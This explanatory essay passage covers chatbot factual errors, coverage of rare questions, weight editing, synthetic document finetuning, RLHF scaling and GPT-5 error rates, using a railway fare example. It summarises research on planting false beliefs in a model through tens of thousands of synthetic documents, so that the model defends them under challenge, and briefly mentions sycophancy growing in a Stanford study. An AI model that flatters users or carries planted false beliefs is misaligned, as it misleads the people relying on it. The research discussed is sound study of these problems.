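The proof assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others, and that the training data has no errors. It doesn't apply to arithmetic, which follows rules, and it doesn't explain errors about facts that appear often, such as Einstein's birthday. The railway's fares are somewhere between random facts and arithmetic, because the age limit is arbitrary, but once a model has it, the answers for children of every age follow.

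Calibration is the assumption that matters most for finished products. Kalai and colleagues argue that such errors are not inevitable, contrary to a common claim. They point out that a program that used a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never make one. The theorem wouldn't apply to this program because it isn't calibrated in the required sense. Training after the base stage can likewise teach a model to abstain. Kalai and Vempala see the theory as a reason to let models consult a database of facts.

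Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only when its confidence is above a level *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At *t* = 0.9 a wrong answer loses 9 points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. Search doesn't remove the problem, because a model that finds nothing can still score higher by guessing under the usual scoring.

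Abstaining only partly solves the coverage problem, because the parent avoids a wrong fare but still doesn't know whether to buy a ticket. The theorem also concerns facts that are rare in the training data, not questions that people rarely ask. A question nobody has asked before may depend on a fact that appears in the training data thousands of times, while hundreds of passengers a day may ask about a platform change that doesn't appear there at all.

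### Rare questions with high stakes

Average coverage can be high even when the most serious questions are not covered. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) gives the share of queries in each subject that a cache could answer.

| Subject | Share of traffic | Answered from the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 35% | 55% |
| Software documentation | 25% | 45% |
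| Conversation | 15% | 12% |
| Finance | 10% | 8% |
| Law | 8% | 10% |
| Medicine | 4% | 6% |
| Other specialised subjects | 3% | 7% |

The overall rate is 34%, but it is 10% or less in medicine, law and finance, where a wrong answer can do the most harm. The exact numbers may be unreliable because the paper's other statistics are inconsistent with each other. It reports an *s* of about 1.2 for code and documentation and says the top tenth of queries account for 45% of the traffic. With *s* at 1.2, the top tenth would account for 68% even if there were only 100 different questions.

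A company can weight each question by the cost of getting it wrong. Suppose the railway has corrections for 9,900 of every 10,000 questions, and a mistake on one of those costs $4. The other 100 are about children travelling alone or missed medical appointments, and a mistake on one of those costs $2,000. Coverage is 99% by number of questions, but only 17% by cost ($39,600 out of $239,600). Logs are a poor guide to these serious questions, because one may not appear until a passenger urgently needs the answer. The railway has to ask its staff what could go wrong and write answers for those cases in advance.

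### Questions that change with the news

Some questions are new because the world has changed. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) covers 32,608 different queries from daily lists of trending Google searches, and only 24% of them appeared on two or more dates. A company that corrected its answers to one day's queries would find most of those queries missing from the next day's list. Trending searches are an extreme case, though, because a query gets onto the list by suddenly becoming popular.

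Other questions keep the same wording while the right answer changes. Passengers ask "Is the 8:15 running?" every morning, and a Good-Turing estimate counts each one as a repeat. A correction from Monday could be wrong on Tuesday. The assistant needs a live timetable to answer these questions, since an employee correcting individual answers would have to keep doing so indefinitely.

The mix of questions also changes over time. On Chatbot Arena, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. When Cui and colleagues tuned one cache's cutoff on the first tenth of a stream of questions that arrived one subject at a time, its errors had reached more than 11 times the limit by the end of the stream.

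A company can reduce this problem by splitting its log by date instead of at random. For example, it could group the questions from January to June, then count how many of July's questions have no match among them. That count would include new questions caused by drift. Repeating it each month would show whether new questions are arriving faster than employees can correct the model's answers to old ones.

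## Testing whether a correction reaches other questions

Employees write corrections for questions that people have already asked, but many of the next questions will have new wording or new details. A correction that works for only one wording adds very little coverage in the long tail of rare questions. If the correction gets the model to apply the rule about children under six, it also helps with questions that families haven't asked yet.

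A fix can also do damage, so the railway has to add up its effect on all questions:

$$\text{gain per day} = \sum_q f_q\,\big(a_q^{\text{after}} - a_q^{\text{before}}\big)$$

Here *f_q* is how often people ask question *q* each day, and *a_q* is the chance that the answer is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that two of the railway's 5,000 daily questions match the one in the complaint, 40 are other questions about children's fares, and 4,958 are about something else. A stored answer that raises accuracy on the matching question from 10% to 100% adds 1.8 right answers a day. If retraining does the same and also raises accuracy on the 40 other fare questions by 50 percentage points, the gain is 21.8. But if retraining also lowers accuracy on the remaining 4,958 by half a percentage point, the railway loses 24.8 right answers a day, a net loss of about 3.

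### A five-part test

The railway can check for carry-over and damage with five groups of questions.

| Group | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The corrected question | Does a five-year-old need a ticket? | No |
| Paraphrases | Do I have to pay for my daughter, who's five? | No |
| Altered versions with a different answer | Does a seven-year-old need a ticket? | Yes |
| Logical consequences | What do two adults and a toddler pay? | Two adult fares |
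| Unrelated questions | Does my dog need a ticket? | The same as before the fix |

An employee should write the questions before anyone makes the fix and keep them out of the training data. The last group should include some questions that look similar, like the one about the dog, and some that don't, such as how to claim a refund.

The next table gives invented results for three fixes, as the share of right answers in each group.

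| Group | Before | Stored answer | Narrow edit | Rule learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The corrected question | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrases | 10% | 10% | 85% | 92% |
| Altered versions | 95% | 95% | 30% | 94% |
| Logical consequences | 15% | 15% | 35% | 80% |
| Unrelated questions | 90% | 90% | 84% | 90% |

The narrow edit does well on the first two rows, but the model now also answers that seven-year-olds travel free. The original model did well on the altered versions only because it answered every question by saying to buy a ticket. To avoid rewarding a model for always giving the same answer, the railway can pair each question about a younger child with one about an older child and count the pair as correct only if both answers are right. A model that always says to buy a ticket would then get none of the pairs right, although it gets half the separate questions right.

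A wrong answer about a consequence of an edited fact can have several causes. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates them by asking about the edited fact in new words, then about an unedited fact, then a question that needs both. If the model correctly answers that toddlers travel free and gives the right adult fare, but still gets the family's total wrong, it has failed to combine the two facts.

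### Edits often miss the consequences

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests what else changes after an edit to a model's weights. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then list Prince as Nicholas's sibling. Because Prince founded Paisley Park Records, the model should also name Nicholas when asked about the siblings of the label's founder. It should give the same name for Prince's mother as before.

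The researchers counted only edits that successfully changed the target fact, and only test questions whose relevant facts the model could state correctly before the edit. The table shows average accuracy for three editing methods on GPT-2.

| What the question tests | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that follow logically from the edit | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Facts about the new answer, such as the new sibling's job | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
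| The edited fact, with the subject described indirectly | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Other facts about the subject, which should not change | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

When a question used another name for the same subject, the edits were at least 86.8% accurate across all the models. A company that tested only different names would have thought the edits had worked well. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked much better than editing the weights. It beat ROME by 29 points on a LLaMA model, averaged over three sets of edits.

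Those models are long out of date, but newer tests have found similar weaknesses. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied recent editing methods to Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. One edit changed a model's answer about the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Given the start of a sentence saying what her native language is *not*, the model still completed it with "English". Even when the researchers edited in the statement that her native language was not English, the model answered "English" when asked what it was.

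All nine methods failed on such negative questions across four datasets. They also did much worse when the model had to judge whether the new fact was true or false. The researchers suspect that editing mainly ties the subject's name to the new answer and largely ignores the words between them. This would explain why an edit can pass a paraphrase test but fail on an altered question.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that edits succeeded significantly less often when the edited models answered questions under realistic conditions. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that edited models are much less accurate on questions that take several steps than on the edited fact itself, and that the gap is larger in smaller models. It also tested edits made through the prompt, so putting a correction there doesn't guarantee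 that the model will reason correctly from it.

### Training on many documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared editing with synthetic document finetuning. In synthetic document finetuning, a language model writes articles, textbook pages and other documents that assume a fact is true, and engineers train the target model on them. The researchers used 24 false facts, so if a model's answer matched one, it had probably learned that answer from their training. One false fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, rather than about 350°F.

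They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents for each fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. They gave it tasks that never mentioned the fact, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a bakery or estimating its maintenance budget. The trained model often used the false fact, as did a model that had the fact in its prompt. Models edited with AlphaEdit, the method designed to limit damage to other facts, mostly did not. The variety of the documents was a key reason the training worked better than repeating the fact in other words.

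The prompted and trained models differed more when challenged. In one test, a second model argued against the false fact over four turns. The prompted model often abandoned the fact, while the trained one usually defended it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that training models to accept facts from a prompt works better than prompting alone, but that the models still abandon those facts when challenged repeatedly.

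These results are good evidence that a model can apply a fact it learned in training to questions several steps away, though a model judged the answers and the researchers skipped any that didn't clearly fit either version of the fact. Training also worked less well for facts that contradicted basic science. A model trained to accept a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

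A railway's age limit probably doesn't contradict anything the model knows, so it should be easier to teach than a false law of gravity. But 40,000 documents is a lot of training for one rule. Without the web pages and a marker at the start of each document, the model also brought up the new fact in answers to unrelated questions.

### Instructions that spread too far

A user can describe a change in a sentence, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss," but applying it only to those emails is difficult. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, tested this with 100 instructions that applied only in some situations. One asked for code without explanations in reply to specific Python questions. It applied to a question about how to write a queue in Python, but not to the similar-looking question of whether Python or Julia was more popular.

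Their method, C3PO, has GPT-4 write relevant prompts and similar-looking irrelevant ones, and adds unrelated prompts from an existing collection. It then adjusts the model to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{preference}}(\text{relevant}) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{imitate}}(\text{unrelated}) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{imitate}}(\text{similar-looking})$$

The first term trains the model to prefer answers that follow the instruction. The other two train it to keep giving its original answers elsewhere, and the two λs set their weights.

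In the table, the first score measures how much better the model followed the instruction where it applied. The second measures how much its behaviour changed where the instruction did not apply, so lower is better. The overall score averages the first score and one minus the second.

| Method | Change where relevant | Change where irrelevant | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
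| The same, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Imitating corrected answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| Preference training on relevant prompts only | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

Putting the instruction in the prompt worked best where the instruction was relevant, but it also changed many answers that should have stayed the same. Asking the model to think about relevance first reduced these unwanted changes, but it also made the model follow the instruction less often where it applied. C3PO gave the best balance because its training data included cases where nothing should change.

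The exact scores apply to Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, and newer models may be better at judging when an instruction applies. GPT-4 also scored most of the answers. The lesson for training data should still hold. The railway should include examples about seven-year-olds and dogs, because examples about five-year-olds alone don't show the model where free travel ends.

### RLHF on unfamiliar requests

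Edits and instructions start from one correction, while RLHF combines thousands of judgements. InstructGPT's tests on new customers suggested that the result carried over, but they didn't separate the effects of reinforcement learning and imitating good answers. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods using the same 7-billion-weight LLaMA base model.

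One experiment trained models to summarise Reddit posts and then tested them on news articles. Another tested models trained to follow instructions on two unfamiliar sets of instructions. The instructions in the harder set had several steps that built on one another. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with reference answers.

RLHF beat plain fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. To see whether its performance also dropped less on unfamiliar inputs, the researchers measured the generalisation gap, which is performance on familiar inputs minus performance on unfamiliar ones. For example, if plain fine-tuning scored 50% on familiar inputs and 40% on unfamiliar ones, while RLHF scored 65% and 55% (invented figures), RLHF would do better on both, but both methods would have the same gap of 10 points.

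The measured gaps were similar for news summaries and the easier set of instructions, but RLHF had a clearly smaller gap on the harder set. On the easier set, RLHF's win rate against plain fine-tuning also rose slightly, by about 3.5%, on the unfamiliar instructions. So there is some evidence that RLHF carries over better to very different requests, but much of its advantage is better performance everywhere.

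RLHF also made summaries less varied. A railway may want every parent to get the same answer, but when that answer is wrong, less variety means more parents get the same mistake. The experiments used models from 2023 and did not test whether the models gave correct facts about a particular company.

### Does more feedback keep helping?

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained more than 20 models of 9 billion to 200 billion parameters on chat, mathematics and code. They used over 200,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Scores on most reasoning tests rose quickly at first and then levelled off, although the reward kept rising.

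Sampling more than four answers to each prompt also added little. With a reward model of 32 billion weights, four answers per prompt raised the average score on five tests from 50.7 to 53.5, and sixteen raised it to 53.6. With the same reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for the smallest trained model to 1.9% for the largest.

Reward models benefited more from extra data, particularly from a wider range of questions. In a test on mathematics, training on more questions worked better than training on more solutions to the same questions. Feedback on each step of a solution helped with mathematics but did not reliably help with code or science questions, for which the researchers had no such feedback.

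Later work supports the emphasis on variety and quality. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an experiment in which increasing the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50% made performance worse. The paper suggests that good training prompts are scarce.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, give a theoretical reason for diminishing returns. For a simplified reward model, they prove an upper limit on generalisation error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the amount of data, so a company needs four times as much data to halve the limit. The proof requires the data to cover the key features of the task. If none of the railway's examples involves a child's age, the proof guarantees nothing about children's fares, however many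 adult fares the raters judge.

These studies suggest that raters should spend additional time on unfamiliar kinds of questions rather than on more examples of familiar ones. The studies don't show that human feedback has reached its limit, because Hou and colleagues tested particular training methods on models that companies have since replaced, and they suspect that errors in the reward model held back their results.

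### Snap, Crackle and John

In October 2025, Mind Matters' *Verify, Then Trust* argued that programmers improve language models by putting "Band-Aids" on known mistakes. One example is the riddle "John's mother had three children. Their names were Snap, Crackle and…?" Models used to answer "Pop", after the cartoon characters on Rice Krispies boxes. The article reports that they now answer "John" and concludes that programmers patched the mistake.

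The article gives no evidence of what changed the answer. Someone may have patched it, but a newer model may also be better at taking the first sentence into account. Or the riddle and its answer may have been in the newer model's training data, in which case the model could pass without anyone having tried to fix the error.

The five groups of questions can help tell these explanations apart.

| Group | Question | Right answer |
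|---|---|---|
| Original | The riddle as printed | John |
| Paraphrase | A woman has three children, including John. Two are called Snap and Crackle. Who is the third? | John |
| Altered version | John's aunt had three children. Their names were Snap, Crackle and…? | The riddle doesn't say |
| Consequence | In the original riddle, what are the names of John's siblings? | Snap and Crackle |
| Unrelated | Which three characters advertise Rice Krispies? | Snap, Crackle and Pop |

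If a model answers only the original riddle correctly, it has probably stored or memorised the answer. If it says "John" about the aunt's children or the cereal characters, the correction is affecting questions it shouldn't. To show general improvement, a tester would need dozens of new, private riddles with the same kind of trap, and dated versions of the model from before and after the change. Mind Matters reports no such comparison, so a 2026 model's correct answer to the printed riddle wouldn't show whether the model had improved generally.

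The article's other examples have similar problems. In 2024, ChatGPT drew four elephants in a picture that was supposed to have none, and gave a driver teeth when the user had asked for a woman without any. In 2025, the elephants were gone, but the driver still had teeth and a strange mass of hair had appeared behind her. This fits the idea that old errors can persist while new ones appear, but two pictures are weak evidence because the same request can produce a different picture each time.

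The article also says that ChatGPT can now do difficult mathematics because programmers built software for it and a "mixture of experts" sends questions there. Sending a calculation to separate software is normally called tool use, while "mixture of experts" normally refers to a model that uses only some parts of its own network for each token. The article is right that people build such tools, but a calculator that can multiply 5,623 by 9,622 can also multiply any other pair of ordinary numbers. Proving that people made a fix therefore doesn't show that it is only a patch for particular questions.

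### Error rates on real questions

The best evidence of general improvement comes from questions that weren't chosen for being famous. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 gives error rates, with web search enabled, on prompts representative of ChatGPT's traffic.

| Model | Answers with at least one major factual error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.6% |
| GPT-5, fast version | 11.6% |
| o3, an earlier reasoning model | 22.0% |
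| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.8% |

Patching famous riddles would not easily produce improvements this large, because ordinary traffic contains so many different questions. However, OpenAI ran the test itself and used a language model to find the errors. People who checked individual claims agreed with that model 75% of the time. The figures are also more than a year old and don't describe current models.

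There is also good reason to doubt that errors simply disappear. Almost one in 20 of the best model's answers still had a major error, and an average doesn't show whether those errors concern the same subjects as before. The Stanford study found that sycophancy had grown while other weaknesses disappeared, and training introduced a new fault in Cursor's programming model. A company therefore has to repeat old tests and keep writing new ones, even as its model's average error rate falls.

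The GPT-5 figures also don't show how much of the improvement came from human feedback. The reasoning version made fewer errors than the fast one, which suggests that reasoning helped, but o3 also reasoned before answering and did much worse. OpenAI changed several things between these models. Every model could search the web, so the comparison can't show what search contributed either.

To separate the effects of new feedback training from those of search, a company would have to change one at a time. It could test the same model with and without the training, and with and without search.

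| Error rate | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Without new feedback | 20% | 10% |
| With new feedback | 15% | 8% |

Feedback removes 5 points of error without search but only 2 with it, because feedback and search fix some of the same errors. Their separate gains add up to 15 points, but together they remove only 12. The company could repeat the test with a larger model and with more reasoning.

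Some evidence suggests that the gains from model size and from feedback overlap. Larger models gained less from RLHF in Hou and colleagues' experiments, and less from written feedback in Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend's. But a capable model could find most of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' planted errors without help. A larger model still can't work out the age at which the railway starts charging for children, and a search can't find that rule until someone has written it down.
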